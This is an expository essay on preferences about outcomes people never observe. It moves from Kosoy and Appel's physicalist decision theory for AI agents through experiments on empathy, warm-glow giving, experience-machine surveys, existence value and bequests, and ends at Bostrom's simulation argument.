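The earlier example of two simulated days involves an ordinary preference, with a utility of −50 for the painful day and 10 for the contented day. Subtracting each utility from 10 converts them into losses of 60 and 0.

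| What the world runs | The loss you intend | The loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| neither day | 10 | 60 |
| only the painful day | 60 | 60 |
| only the contented day | 0 | 50 |
| both days | 50 | 50 |

Each number in the last column is the highest intended loss among all rows in which at least the same days run. For instance, if neither day seems to be running, the agent must still allow for the painful day, so it acts on a loss of 60.

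The agent will still press the button, since swapping the painful day for the contented one lowers its loss from 60 to 50. But it values the swap at only 10 units, when it should value it at 60. It won't give up anything to switch the machine off before the painful day begins, although you would have valued that at 50. If the contented day is already running elsewhere, the agent also sees no benefit in pressing the button, because it considers having both days no worse than having only the contented one.

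It follows that the destruction of everything is always the worst possible outcome, and that creating another world, cut off from ours, can never make things worse. A selfish agent has to regard its own death as the worst thing that can happen to it. The loss function that Kosoy and Appel propose for selfish agents depends only on the best-off copy of the agent, so if one copy is on holiday, torturing another does not increase the loss.

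Most people can imagine a life worse than no life and a world worse than no world, so the principle conflicts with common preferences. Kosoy and Appel thought the most plausible response was that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but human beings are not perfect physicalists. They also considered that the formalism might be wrong, or that we should accept its odd consequences. Another suggestion was that nobody can be sure what follows death, and an agent that gives some probability to an afterlife can rank death above the worst outcome without violating the principle.

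None of these is a good account of someone who wants the machine switched off because she thinks a painful day is worse than no day at all. She has no theory about an afterlife for simulated people, and she isn't obviously confused about physics.

Kosoy and Appel thought that an AI with such preferences might still behave acceptably most of the time, since it would rarely have to choose between destroying everything and something worse. They noted one exception, an AI that has to satisfy two people, Alice and Bob, with conflicting wishes. It might create a separate world for each of them, and it would consider this a good compromise even if Alice's world contained things that Bob regards as atrocities. Those worlds would be much like sealed simulations, where a preference about unobserved suffering matters most.

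### The 2025 revision

A revised version of the theory, published in 2025 with mathematics by Kosoy, removes the monotonicity principle. It starts by defining which beliefs an agent may hold about γ and α. These beliefs, called *computationalist hypotheses*, must satisfy two conditions similar to the tests above. The correct sheet must be in α, and if a belief leaves several sheets open, it must allow that any of them could be correct. Under these conditions, an agent can't be sure that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the world has worked it out.

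The new *conservative bridge transform* first applies the old one, then keeps only the maximal results. These leave as many sheets open as possible, so the world runs no more computations than the agent's belief requires. A few further steps ensure that the result is a computationalist hypothesis.

| The lamp | Possible α under the original transform | Possible α under the conservative transform |
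|---|---|---|
| lit | {1} | {1} |
| dark | {2, 3}, {2} or {3} | {2, 3} |

When the lamp is dark, the agent can now conclude that the world doesn't determine whether the answer is 2 or 3. Likewise, an agent that knows the sealed machine is off, and sees nothing else that depends on the painful day, can conclude that nobody is running that day. The agent can then act on the intended losses in the previous table, so pressing the button is worth the full 60 units and switching the machine off is worth 50.

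The revision includes proofs that the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis and leaves any computationalist hypothesis unchanged. The transform can therefore produce every computationalist hypothesis, including ones on which the world isn't running certain programs. The revision also includes proofs that intersections and mixtures of computationalist hypotheses are computationalist, and that if the world runs one program exactly when a second program returns 0, it must also run the second program, at least in part. These properties suggest that the definition is natural, but they don't show that it captures what people mean by running a program.

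The revised theory also allows more kinds of selfish preference. An agent with several copies no longer has to care only about the best-off one, so one copy's torture can count against another's holiday, although exact duplicates still count only once.

Making a belief more precise should only rule out possibilities, as it did in the original version, but under the conservative transform it can also add them. Suppose that a program can return 1 or 2 and that there is only one possible physical history. An agent that knows nothing about the answer concludes that α is {1, 2} and therefore that the world is definitely not running the program. If the agent instead believes that the answer is 1, it concludes that α is {1} and that the world is running the program. The first conclusion was too confident, because the agent knew of no connection between the program and the world and took that to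 mean there was none.

Kosoy and Appel had already mentioned a similar way of avoiding monotonicity in their original work, but they set it aside because they expected it to interfere with learning. Nobody has yet shown whether it does. The theory has no regret bounds, so there is no proof that such an agent would learn to do well. Proving such bounds is now the most important item on the theory's research agenda. Another aim is to find reasonable requirements that only one bridge transform could meet.

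For someone who cares about hidden suffering, the two versions err differently. The original agent can never rule out that a painful program is running, so it won't give up anything to prevent one. The revised agent will make sacrifices to prevent one, but it may assume that no one is suffering wherever its description of the world gives no sign of it. It can guard against this by also considering more detailed hypotheses about the world, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give them.

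## Experiments on helping and giving without learning the result

Kosoy and Appel's agents care about hidden suffering if their loss function includes it. Human preferences aren't written down, so psychologists and economists have to infer them from what people do. A direct test is to offer people a chance to help someone, but promise only some of them that they will learn the result. If the others help just as often, they evidently didn't need that promise to help. In the button example, an experimenter would promise half the participants a log of the simulated day.

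### Sharing the joy

Psychologists who study helping often use "empathy" to mean a warm, sympathetic feeling toward someone in need. People who feel it tend to help more, but psychologists disagree about why. According to the *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, empathy makes people want the other person to be better off for her own sake. According to the *empathic-joy hypothesis*, it makes them want to share her joy when things improve. If the empathic-joy hypothesis is right, people have much less reason to help when they don't expect to learn whether things improved.

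The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested the two hypotheses in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). In their first experiment, they led participants to feel either low or high empathy for a young woman in need, then gave them a chance to help her. Some participants expected feedback about her improvement if they helped, and the others expected none. If participants who feel high empathy help in order to share the woman's joy, they should help less when they expect no feedback. The lack of feedback shouldn't deter them if they help for her sake, because she benefits either way.

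In the other two experiments, participants chose whether to receive an update on a needy person's condition after learning that the chance of improvement was 20, 50 or 80 percent. Suppose good news would bring an empathic participant 10 units of joy and bad news would cause her 10 units of distress. At 80 percent, she expects (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 10) = 6 units from the update, and at 20 percent she expects −6. If she wants joy, she should ask for the update when the odds are good and avoid it when they are bad, but if she is concerned about the person, she may want to know however bad the odds are.

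None of the three experiments produced the pattern that the empathic-joy hypothesis predicts, and the results of all three fit the empathy-altruism hypothesis.

The first experiment is the most relevant to the button, because its participants could do something for the woman. In the other two, participants could only decide whether to hear about someone, and they might have chosen to hear out of curiosity.

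If feedback had increased helping in the first experiment, the result would have been harder to interpret. A promise of feedback suggests that somebody will check on the woman, so participants might reasonably think their help is more likely to work. A pure altruist would then also help more often when expecting feedback, so researchers could still disagree about why feedback increased helping.

### Believing without hearing

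Participants who expect no news about the young woman can still picture her getting better and enjoy the thought. So the first experiment is evidence that hearing good news isn't why empathic people help, but they could still be helping for the pleasure of believing that their help worked.

Batson and his colleagues tested other selfish explanations by giving people an easier way to get what they supposedly wanted. In several experiments, participants watched someone they believed was reacting badly to electric shocks, and could offer to take the remaining shocks themselves. The experimenters told some participants they would have to keep watching if they refused, and told others they could stop. Anyone who only wants to avoid an upsetting sight should refuse if she can stop watching. This option made people less likely to help if they mainly felt distressed, but not if they mainly felt empathy.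 However, a person who stops watching still believes the shocks are continuing, so she might help to avoid having that on her mind.

In another experiment, participants expected to be able to spare someone from shocks, but some then lost the opportunity by chance. Among those who felt high empathy, mood improved more when the other person escaped the shocks, whether or not the participant had helped. Unlike the person who presses the button, though, these participants learned that the other person was safe.

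The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes Batson's research as compelling but not conclusive. In some of the experiments, he and his colleagues took great care to convince participants that nobody would know if they refused to help. But many people believe in a God who sees everything and punishes those who ignore others in need, and no laboratory procedure could convince them that God wouldn't know. The drug in the sealed simulation has the same limitation, because if you expect to answer for your choice after you die, you have a selfish reason to press the button.

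Other explanations are neither selfish nor altruistic. A participant's ultimate goal may be to follow a moral principle or a rule of her culture, rather than to help the woman recover. She may also press the button out of habit, much as she might hold a door open for whoever is behind her. Someone who has often been thanked for helping might keep doing it where no thanks are possible, without acting on any ultimate desire.

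### A gift that changes nothing

Economists have focused on a different distinction, between caring about what a gift achieves and benefiting from the act of giving. A *pure altruist* cares how much money she keeps and how much the charity has in total, but not who gave the charity its money. James Andreoni called the private benefit that a giver gets from her own act of giving *warm glow*. An *impure altruist* has both motives.

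Crumpler and Grossman, in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving* (2008), tried to isolate warm glow by ensuring that participants' gifts didn't change how much the charity received. Each participant chose one of ten charities, such as the American Cancer Society or Doctors Without Borders, to receive $10 from the experimenter. The participant also got $10 to divide between herself and the charity. The experimenter then reduced the original $10 donation by whatever amount she gave.

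| You pass to the charity | You keep | The experimenter gives | The charity receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $2 | $8 | $8 | $10 |
| $10 | $0 | $0 | $10 |

A pure altruist keeps the whole $10, because the charity gets the same amount anyway. Suppose instead that a participant values each dollar she keeps at 1 unit, and that giving brings her a warm glow worth 1.5 units for the first dollar, 1.2 for the second and 0.9 for the third. She gives two dollars and keeps the rest, although she knows her gift makes no difference to the charity.

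The experiment took place at Saint Cloud State University in Minnesota, where 144 people made decisions in six sessions. The amounts were $10 in the first five sessions and $15 in the last. After the decisions, the experimenters asked each participant how much a charity would have received in total if she had given it part of her money. The main analysis covers the 102 people who answered correctly. On average, they gave 21 percent of their money, and about 57 percent of them gave something.

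A participant who misunderstood the rules could err only by giving, so confusion would look like warm glow. In the last four sessions, the decision form included a quiz about the rules just before the choice. Among participants who passed the later check of their understanding, 77 percent gave something in the two earlier sessions, and 51 percent still gave in the last four. The quiz may have removed some confusion, or it may have led participants to think that giving was pointless.

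This experiment is like selling a button that isn't connected to anything, because the experimenter holds the result fixed. People who pay for such a button may still care about the simulated day, since the experiment can't measure how much they would pay to change it. The people who gave nothing aren't necessarily altruists, because a selfish person would also have kept everything.

Every dollar that participants gave to the charity saved the experimenter a dollar, and Crumpler and Grossman acknowledge that some participants may have been generous toward him or done what they thought he wanted. *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving* (2011) measures generosity toward the experimenters by giving participants both Crumpler and Grossman's choice and a choice in which the experimenters are the recipients. A person who gives the same amount in both cases may only be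 trying to save the experimenters money.

Crumpler and Grossman also discuss a 2005 experiment by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston that changed the description of the amounts but not the amounts themselves. Some participants heard that they had $18 and their chosen charity had $2, or that they had $15 and it had $5. Others heard that they had started with $20 and that a tax had transferred $2 or $5 to the charity. Participants who knew about the tax gave less when it was larger, by the full $3 difference, while those who didn't know gave no less when the charity started with more. A pure altruist would give the same amount under both descriptions, because she and the charity have the same amounts in each. The result makes sense if people want to have contributed and count a tax they know about as a contribution.

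### Books for a child

In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had suffered extensive fire damage. A foundation gave a fixed amount for books for each child, and the student could add to it. The students knew that nobody else was providing books, so each student's gift determined how much the child received. The American Red Cross delivered the books.

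Each student decided how much to give in six situations, and the experimenters carried out one of the six decisions, chosen at random. The foundation's gift ranged from $4 to $34, and the student had either $40 or $46. A pure altruist might want to split the total of her money and the foundation's gift equally with the child, for example, while someone moved only by warm glow might want to give away half of her own money.

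| The foundation gives | You have | A pure altruist gives | The child then receives | A warm-glow giver gives | The child then receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $46 | $21 | $25 | $23 | $27 |
| $10 | $40 | $15 | $25 | $20 | $30 |
| $4 | $40 | $18 | $22 | $20 | $24 |

Going from the first row to the second moves $6 from the student to the foundation. The pure altruist gives $6 less, so the child's total doesn't change. Economists call this complete crowding out. The warm-glow giver also gives less, because she has less money of her own, but her gift falls by only $3, half of the transfer.

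An impure altruist's gift can also fall by less than the amount transferred. Before Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues' study, experimenters usually measured crowding out at one level of outside giving and inferred impure altruism if crowding out was incomplete. The study shows that this inference fails. If crowding out is 80 percent, for instance, the giver might care four times as much about the charity's total as about her own gift, or she might not care about the total at all.

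A better way to detect pure warm glow is to compare the second and third rows, where the student has $40 and only the foundation's gift differs. The warm-glow giver gives $20 in both. The pure altruist gives $3 less when the foundation gives $6 more, because the child already has more books.

The real students paid attention to how much the child would get. When they had $40 each time, every extra dollar from the foundation reduced their gifts by about 64 cents when outside giving was low and 42 cents when it was high. These results rule out pure warm glow as an explanation of the average student's giving.

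When the experimenters instead moved $6 from the student to the foundation, gifts fell by 97 cents per dollar moved if the foundation started at $4, which is statistically indistinguishable from complete crowding out. If it started at $28, gifts fell by 82 cents per dollar, significantly less than complete crowding out. One would expect this from impure altruists, because another book matters less once the child has plenty, while the act of giving is worth as much to the giver as before. However, the evidence that crowding out differs between the two starting levels is only moderate (*p* = 0.07).

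To estimate the strength of each motive, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues assumed that students maximize

*U* = (1 − α − β) ln *x* + α ln *G* + β ln *g*,

where *x* is the money the student keeps, *G* is the total spent on the child and *g* is the student's own gift. The weight α measures concern for the total and β measures warm glow. For the group as a whole, they estimated α at 0.594 and β at 0.021, so warm glow made up only about 3 percent of the two weights combined. They then fitted the formula to each student separately, which was possible for 78 of them. By this estimate, 37 were pure altruists, 33 were impure altruists and 8 gave only for the warm glow.

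### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Most people in Crumpler and Grossman's experiment gave for some reason other than the charity's total, whereas that total accounts for nearly all the weight in the Pittsburgh estimates. If we apply the Pittsburgh formula to Crumpler and Grossman's choice, where *G* can't change, the best gift is a fraction β/(1 − α) of the participant's money. That is 0.021/0.406, or about 5 percent, but participants actually gave 21 percent on average.

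Part of the gap may come from generosity toward the experimenter, which the Pittsburgh formula doesn't include. The charitable causes also differed. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues warn that their estimates may apply to other humanitarian gifts but apply less well to gifts such as donations to one's old university. Students may also care especially about the result when they are a particular child's only source of additional books.

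The experimental method can also affect the answer. According to Crumpler and Grossman, two earlier studies in which people divided tokens between themselves and a group reached opposite conclusions. Palfrey and Prisbrey found strong evidence of warm glow and no significant evidence of altruism, while Goeree, Holt and Laury found altruism that was not simply warm glow. Palfrey and Prisbrey had varied the personal cost of giving much more, which may have made warm glow easier to detect in their data. Quoting any single percentage as the share of giving done for the sake of the result is therefore risky.

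### Altruism in the economists' sense

The Pittsburgh experiment is more like the button than Crumpler and Grossman's is, because the students could bring about something they would not see. They saw the checks for the Red Cross from a distance, but the procedure gave them no way to watch a child open the books. They still gave $20.82 on average, about half of what they had.

In this research, "pure altruism" means only that a person's choices depend on the total given and not on her own share of it. Suppose a student cares nothing for the child but enjoys thinking that a child somewhere has $25 worth of books. If she has $46 and the foundation gives $4, she gives $21. If she has $40 and the foundation gives $10, she gives $15. A student who wants the child to have the books, and would want it even if she never thought about it again, gives the same amounts. The formula fits both students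 equally well, because the total a student expects when she chooses is also the total she will believe in afterwards.

To separate the two motives, an experimenter would have to offer the student a choice like the one about the asteroid. Under one option, the child gets the books, but the student later receives a false report that a flood destroyed them. Under the other, the child gets nothing, but the student receives a false report that the books arrived. She would remember the offer, however, so neither report would convince her, and experimenters have no drug to make her forget it.

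## Surveys and spending on outcomes people will not experience

Researchers can at least use a questionnaire to ask people to imagine forgetting their choice. Anyone who enters Nozick's experience machine for life forgets having entered, so someone who refuses because the experiences would be unreal has a preference about something she would never notice. Philosophers assumed for decades that most people would refuse, and since about 2010 several researchers have asked people whether they would.

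### Leaving the machine

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in the experience machine all along. In the wording quoted in *a response to experience machine* (2022), an official apologizes for mistakenly connecting them in someone else's place. They can go back to their real life, or stay connected and lose all memory of the conversation.

According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the participants were undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. De Brigard told one group nothing about their real life, and 54 percent wanted to return to it. He told a second group that in real life they were in a maximum-security prison, and only 13 percent wanted to return. He told a third group that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 50 percent wanted to return.

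De Brigard's explanation is *status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. People who refuse to enter the machine because they value reality should also want to leave it, whereas people who simply dislike change should stay wherever they think they already are. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) adds risk aversion as an explanation and gives the example of people who find fulfillment in virtual environments such as Second Life.

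Each group had only about 24 students, so the gap between 54 and 50 percent is a single student. That is too small to show whether wealth in Monaco made reality more attractive. The prison result is much clearer, but it shows only that people will give up reality to avoid a miserable life.

Status quo bias also doesn't easily explain why some students chose to leave, since it should have kept them in the machine. If they had stayed, they would have forgotten the offer, and their lives would have felt the same as before. Perhaps they wanted their lives to be real. But those who were told nothing about the outside may have been curious about it, and the others may have expected to enjoy Monaco. The students were choosing for their own lives, and the study doesn't separate a preference about what is real from a preference about future feelings.

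Basil Smith suggested that people may also stay because leaving means losing their friends and home. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, reports that 71 percent stayed in Smith's version, which emphasized having to start life anew. In De Brigard's similar version, 59 percent stayed. Wanting to keep one's friends is not a bias, and Weijers accepts that such losses may make the bias in De Brigard's results look larger than it is, but thinks that some bias would remain.

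The vignette leaves open whether these friends are simulated people with minds or only convincing images. Someone might stay in the machine for the sake of people with minds, but if the friends are only images, she would be staying for the experience of having friends.

### Advice for Boris

Dan Weijers ran a larger study in August 2012, with first-year philosophy and marketing students in four classes. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's own scenario, 66 preferred reality.

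The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of those who refused ignored some condition of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities. About 9 percent said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing". They were referring to Nozick's first version, which lets people out at intervals to choose new experiences. That last reason is entirely about feelings, so a refusal doesn't by itself show that someone cares about reality.

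Weijers then wrote a scenario intended to remove these distractions. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, switching without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one permanently, and afterwards he will forget the choice and believe that he is in reality. Participants had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on everyone else.

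Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Boris's two lives differ in pleasure as well as in reality. Suppose you think the machine life contains 100 units of pleasure and the real life 40, and that being real is worth another 30 units. You will recommend the machine, because 100 is more than 70, even though you think reality matters a good deal. De Brigard's students may have made a similar trade-off when they preferred the machine to prison.

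Rowland therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online.

| Scenario | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original, choosing for oneself (Weijers) | 79 | 16% |
| Boris, with a much more enjoyable life in the machine (Weijers) | 82 | 54.5% |
| Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 | 10% |

These answers concern whether a fact that doesn't affect Boris's experience is good for him. In Rowland's version, Boris will be equally happy and will believe his life is real whichever option he takes, yet 73 of the 81 respondents recommended reality. Many people evidently reject the experience requirement in cases like this.

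The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the study as badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, so a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain affect well-being, would have had to pick one anyway. Rowland replies that participants explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. People with no preference should also have split roughly evenly between the options. This is a reasonable answer, though an explicit third option would have been better.

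Another weakness is that recommending the real life involves no loss of pleasure. Someone who is 99 percent sure that only pleasure matters still has a reason to recommend reality when the pleasure is equal, because there is a 1 percent chance that reality matters too. The encyclopedia discusses this as the *freebie problem*. Rowland's result therefore indicates which life people favor, but not how much happiness they would give up for reality.

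### How much the status quo explains

The share choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in the first version of Boris's scenario than in Nozick's. Weijers (2019) divides this difference into three steps in a set of conference slides, *There's No Place Like Home*. Cleaning up irrelevant details accounts for 16 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and having the stranger already live half in the machine for the other 12.

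Only the last step removes the status quo directly. An earlier test of the same step on 217 students also gave a difference of about 12 points, from 48 to 60 percent. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce the bias, since the stranger's present life isn't your own. If the effects of both steps are due to status quo bias, removing it would lower refusals from 84 percent to about 60. The bias would then explain a substantial minority of the refusals, but most people would still refuse the machine.

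That calculation is rough, because the effect of each change might depend on which one came first. Choosing for a stranger also removes one's own attachments, which are not necessarily biases. Weijers concludes in the 2013 paper that the improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states affect well-being.

### A pill, and friends who have gone

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 71 percent of participants in a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) refused a briefly described experience machine. When Hindriks and Douven offered a pill instead, the share who accepted rose from 29 to 53 percent.

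Part of this difference may come from a dislike of tanks and electrodes. But the pill also changes what people would be giving up. Someone who takes it still sees her real children and walks down her real street, only with much more pleasant feelings. She might accept the pill and refuse the machine because she cares about contact with the world and doesn't much mind whether her feelings suit her circumstances. The pill study therefore measures willingness to change one's feelings and isn't a cleaner test of whether people value reality.

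In Weijers's later study, 140 American adults considered whether to enter a private machine permanently, where they would meet only simulated people. Life in the machine would be far more enjoyable than ordinary life and free of illness. Forty-two percent accepted, compared with 16 percent of the students in the earlier study. A second group of 101 read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68 percent accepted.

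Weijers infers that people care more about relationships than about reality. The result fits that reading, since the addition removes the real people a participant might have stayed for. But the addition also makes ordinary life lonelier, so a person who cared only about her own feelings would have an extra reason to enter the machine, which would give her the experience of company. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether people want their friends or the experience of having friends.

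### The deceived man, rated by other people

Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron tested reactions to a man much like the secretly despised businessman. Participants rated his life before and after learning of the deception. According to the summary in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, the ratings depended mostly on his state of mind. The deception mattered more when people judged whether he had a "good" or "enviable" life than when they judged whether he was happy.

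So participants gave some weight to facts the man would never discover, but less than philosophers who use the example tend to suggest. In two further experiments, Kneer and Haybron varied people's circumstances and states of mind separately. Circumstances had a sizeable effect on judgments of well-being, but states of mind had a much larger one.

Bronsteen and colleagues added preferences to the comparison. They described a gifted painter called Richard and asked people to rate how well his life had gone for him, from 1 to 7. Different versions of the description varied how happy he was, whether he had wanted to be a painter, or how successful he became. All three affected the ratings, and happiness had an especially strong effect. This suggests that people think getting what one wants is good apart from the pleasure it brings. But Richard knows that he is a painter, so the experiment can't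 show whether people would say the same about a wish that came true without his knowledge.

Weijers says that in his experience people give confident answers about whether an event they never experience can make their lives go worse, then contradict themselves when he asks about being insulted behind their backs. Surveys about the general principle may therefore suggest the opposite view from surveys about specific cases, even when the same person answers both.

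### What philosophers would do

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked philosophers whether they would enter the experience machine. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 13 percent of the 1,642 respondents chose or leaned toward entering, 77 percent chose or leaned toward refusing, and 10 percent gave another answer. Of those who chose a side, 85 percent favored refusing, almost the same share as among Weijers's students.

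In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers say that perhaps they should have asked whether it is rational to enter Nozick's experience machine. They kept his wording and left respondents to fill in the details of the machine, so the answers don't show whether people refused because they care about what is real or for other reasons.

Philosophical training doesn't seem to solve this problem. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, 46 percent of the philosophers who preferred reality misread or resisted the story in some way, compared with 39 percent of other people. Philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions of the story. They have also usually read about the machine in a textbook that presents it as a refutation of hedonism, which may influence their answers.

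The PhilPapers survey also included a question on other minds. About 39 percent of respondents to that question accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 27 percent rejected it or leaned against it. A philosopher in the second group may care deeply about unobserved suffering and still keep her ten dollars in the sealed simulation case, because she may doubt that anyone in the simulation can suffer.

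### Notes that nobody can authenticate

An experiment registered with the AEA RCT Registry (2023), a public record of economists' planned trials, uses real money to study an outcome that the beneficiary can't detect. A participant called Alex will receive two books by the economists Paul Milgrom and Al Roth. The books will contain handwritten notes addressed to him, either genuine ones from Milgrom and Roth or fakes. Alex strictly prefers the genuine notes, but once he has the books, neither he nor anyone else can tell which he received.

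Other participants decide whether to give him the genuine notes. Doing so takes up to $50 out of a surprise bonus he would otherwise receive. They decide once believing that he will be told which notes he has, and once believing that he won't.

Suppose a participant would take $15 from Alex's bonus to get him what he wants if he were going to find out, and $4 if he weren't. The $4 would suggest she thinks he is better off getting what he wants even if he never knows. The other $11 would reflect what she thinks knowing is worth to him. The entry describes the design but gives no results.

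This is one of the few designs that separate the event from the beneficiary's feelings about it, but the chooser's feelings can still influence the result, since she knows which notes she picked and may enjoy thinking that they are genuine. She may also just be following Alex's stated wishes, without any opinion about what is good for him. Because she spends his money, the result would not show how much of her own she would give up.

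The same participants answer three questions about similar cases. Besides the experience machine, they consider John, who pays an extra $100 in tax to help the victims of a flood he never hears about. He would gladly have paid if he had known. Participants say whether the tax makes John better or worse off. His case differs slightly from that of someone who presses the button, because he never had any wish about this flood.

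An art collective bought an Andy Warhol drawing worth $20,000, made 999 copies, mixed them with the original, and sold all 1,000 for $250 each. The remaining question is whether the person who unknowingly owns the original is better off.

The sale is also evidence, since the buyers spent money on an outcome they couldn't check, but we can't tell from the price how much, if anything, they would pay for an original that nobody could identify. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $20,000 drawing is worth $20. Even a buyer who valued an undetectable original at its full price would be paying the other $230 for something else, such as the joke or a share in a well-known stunt.

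### Paying for places one will never see

People also say they would pay to protect wild places they never expect to visit. Economists use the term *existence value* for what a thing is worth to someone apart from any use she will make of it. For example, a woman in the desert might want a colony of Arctic seabirds to survive, although she will never travel north. Ticket sales and hotel bills don't reflect this value, because she spends nothing to see the birds.

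To measure it, economists use *contingent valuation* surveys, which describe a plan and ask whether people would pay for it. A survey might ask whether a household would accept a one-time tax to protect the colony, with the amount varying between households. If half of them would accept a tax of $20, the median household's stated value is $20. Ten million households paying $20 each would contribute $200 million, so small differences in people's answers can change the total by a large amount.

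The respondents don't hand over the money, so they may say yes to seem generous. Their answers are more informative if they believe the tax might really be imposed, remember what else they could buy, and understand what the plan would achieve. Even then, an answer doesn't show whether a respondent values the birds' survival or the pleasure of thinking about it. The woman may also see the birds in a documentary, so they aren't hidden from her.

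Half of the philosophers who answered the PhilPapers question on environmental ethics leaned toward a non-anthropocentric view, on which nature matters for more than what it does for people. Some of them may value only the experiences of animals, while others may value a forest or a species that feels nothing. A survey about seabirds can't distinguish these two views, because the birds presumably have experiences too.

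### A thousand birds or a hundred thousand

The most serious objection to contingent valuation is *insensitivity to scope*: the amount people say they would pay may hardly rise as the amount of good increases. Suppose people in one group say they would each pay $20 to save 1,000 birds, and people in another say they would each pay $20 to save 100,000. Critics conclude that people who answer this way are paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which they can get from either plan.

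Saving many more birds can still be worth far more even if, as a defender might argue, each additional bird matters less once there are plenty. Suppose the colony has a million birds and value rises with the logarithm of the number that survive, so each extra bird adds less. Preventing the loss of 100,000 birds is then worth ln(1,000,000/900,000), or about 0.105. Preventing the loss of 1,000 is worth ln(1,000,000/999,000), or about 0.001. The larger rescue is worth about 105 times as much as the smaller one.

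Other replies are stronger. A household can't pay a hundred times as much for everything it cares about, although a tight budget would rarely lead it to offer exactly $20 in both cases. People who see only one of the two numbers may not know whether it is large. Some may also care about the survival of the colony and believe that neither loss would threaten it, or may ignore the figure because they doubt that anyone could save exactly that many birds. Showing the same people both plans would help test whether seeing only one number explains their answers, though it might also prompt them to offer more for the higher number just to seem consistent.

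People who pay the same amount to save different numbers of birds may still care about the birds. Evidence that they don't would be that they pay just as much for a plan that saves none. Crumpler and Grossman's experiment came closer to this test, because its gifts made no difference to the charity. Payments that rise with the number of birds wouldn't prove concern for the birds either, since a bigger rescue, like a more reliable button, may simply be more pleasant to think about.

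### Wills and life insurance

Bequests look like good evidence of preferences about unobserved outcomes. People who leave money in a will never see what the recipients do with it. If they saved in order to leave it, they gave up things they could have enjoyed for the sake of events after their death.

The amount of money people leave is a poor measure of how much they care about their heirs. People don't know how long they will live, so someone who cares nothing for her heirs may save for a very old age and die early with most of her savings unspent. Her will shows that she prefers one heir to another, but she gives up nothing by naming one, and the size of her estate reflects her fear of running out of money. She could reduce that fear by buying an annuity, which pays an income for as long as she lives and leaves nothing afterwards. Declining a fairly priced annuity is better evidence that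 she wants her children to inherit, though she may also decline it because she distrusts the company or might need a large sum for medical care.

An inheritance can also be part of an exchange. A father may expect his children to visit more often if he might leave them the house, and a university may thank a donor in advance for a future gift. Both the father and the donor benefit while they are alive, so they have reasons to promise the gift even if they don't care what happens after they die. But if they don't care, they have little reason not to change the will secretly.

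Life insurance is harder to explain as an accident, because the buyer pays premiums now for a sum that is paid out only after he dies. He may buy it to please his wife or because a lender requires it. He may also want peace of mind, but as with Lincoln and the piglets, getting peace of mind from the policy suggests he already cares about his family.

Secrecy removes some of the other motives. Suppose a man arranges for his estranged daughter to receive money anonymously after his death, and never tells her about it. He can't expect the gift to bring him visits while he is alive or gratitude after he dies. He may still be easing his conscience, and he can take satisfaction in the gift for the rest of his life.

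## Simulation arguments and the preferences they depend on

A man who secretly leaves money to his estranged daughter affects a life he will never see. A civilization able to simulate whole human lives could affect billions of lives it will never see, by deciding whether those people exist and whether their days are contented or painful. What such civilizations want may also matter to us, because we can't be certain we aren't among the people they simulate.

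### Counting simulated people

Nick Bostrom published the best-known *simulation argument* in 2003. It concerns *ancestor simulations*, which recreate the history of a civilization's forebears in enough detail that the people in them are conscious. Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and that a technologically mature civilization could afford an enormous number of these simulations. He concludes that at least one of three things is true:

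1. Almost no civilizations at our stage survive to reach technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilizations want to run ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Let *m* be the share of civilizations that reach maturity, *i* the share of those that run ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number that each of them runs. If every history contains about the same number of people, the fraction of people who live in simulations is

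*miN* / (*miN* + 1).

There are *miN* simulated histories for each unsimulated one, and the 1 stands for the unsimulated history. Suppose that one civilization in ten reaches maturity and that each interested civilization runs a million simulations.

| Share of mature civilizations that run ancestor simulations | Simulated histories per unsimulated one | Fraction of people in simulations |
|---|---|---|
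| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 99.998% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 9% |
| none | 0 | 0% |

The preferences of potential simulators hardly affect the result unless almost none of them want to run simulations. With a larger *N*, even fewer would have to want to run them before their preferences made a difference.

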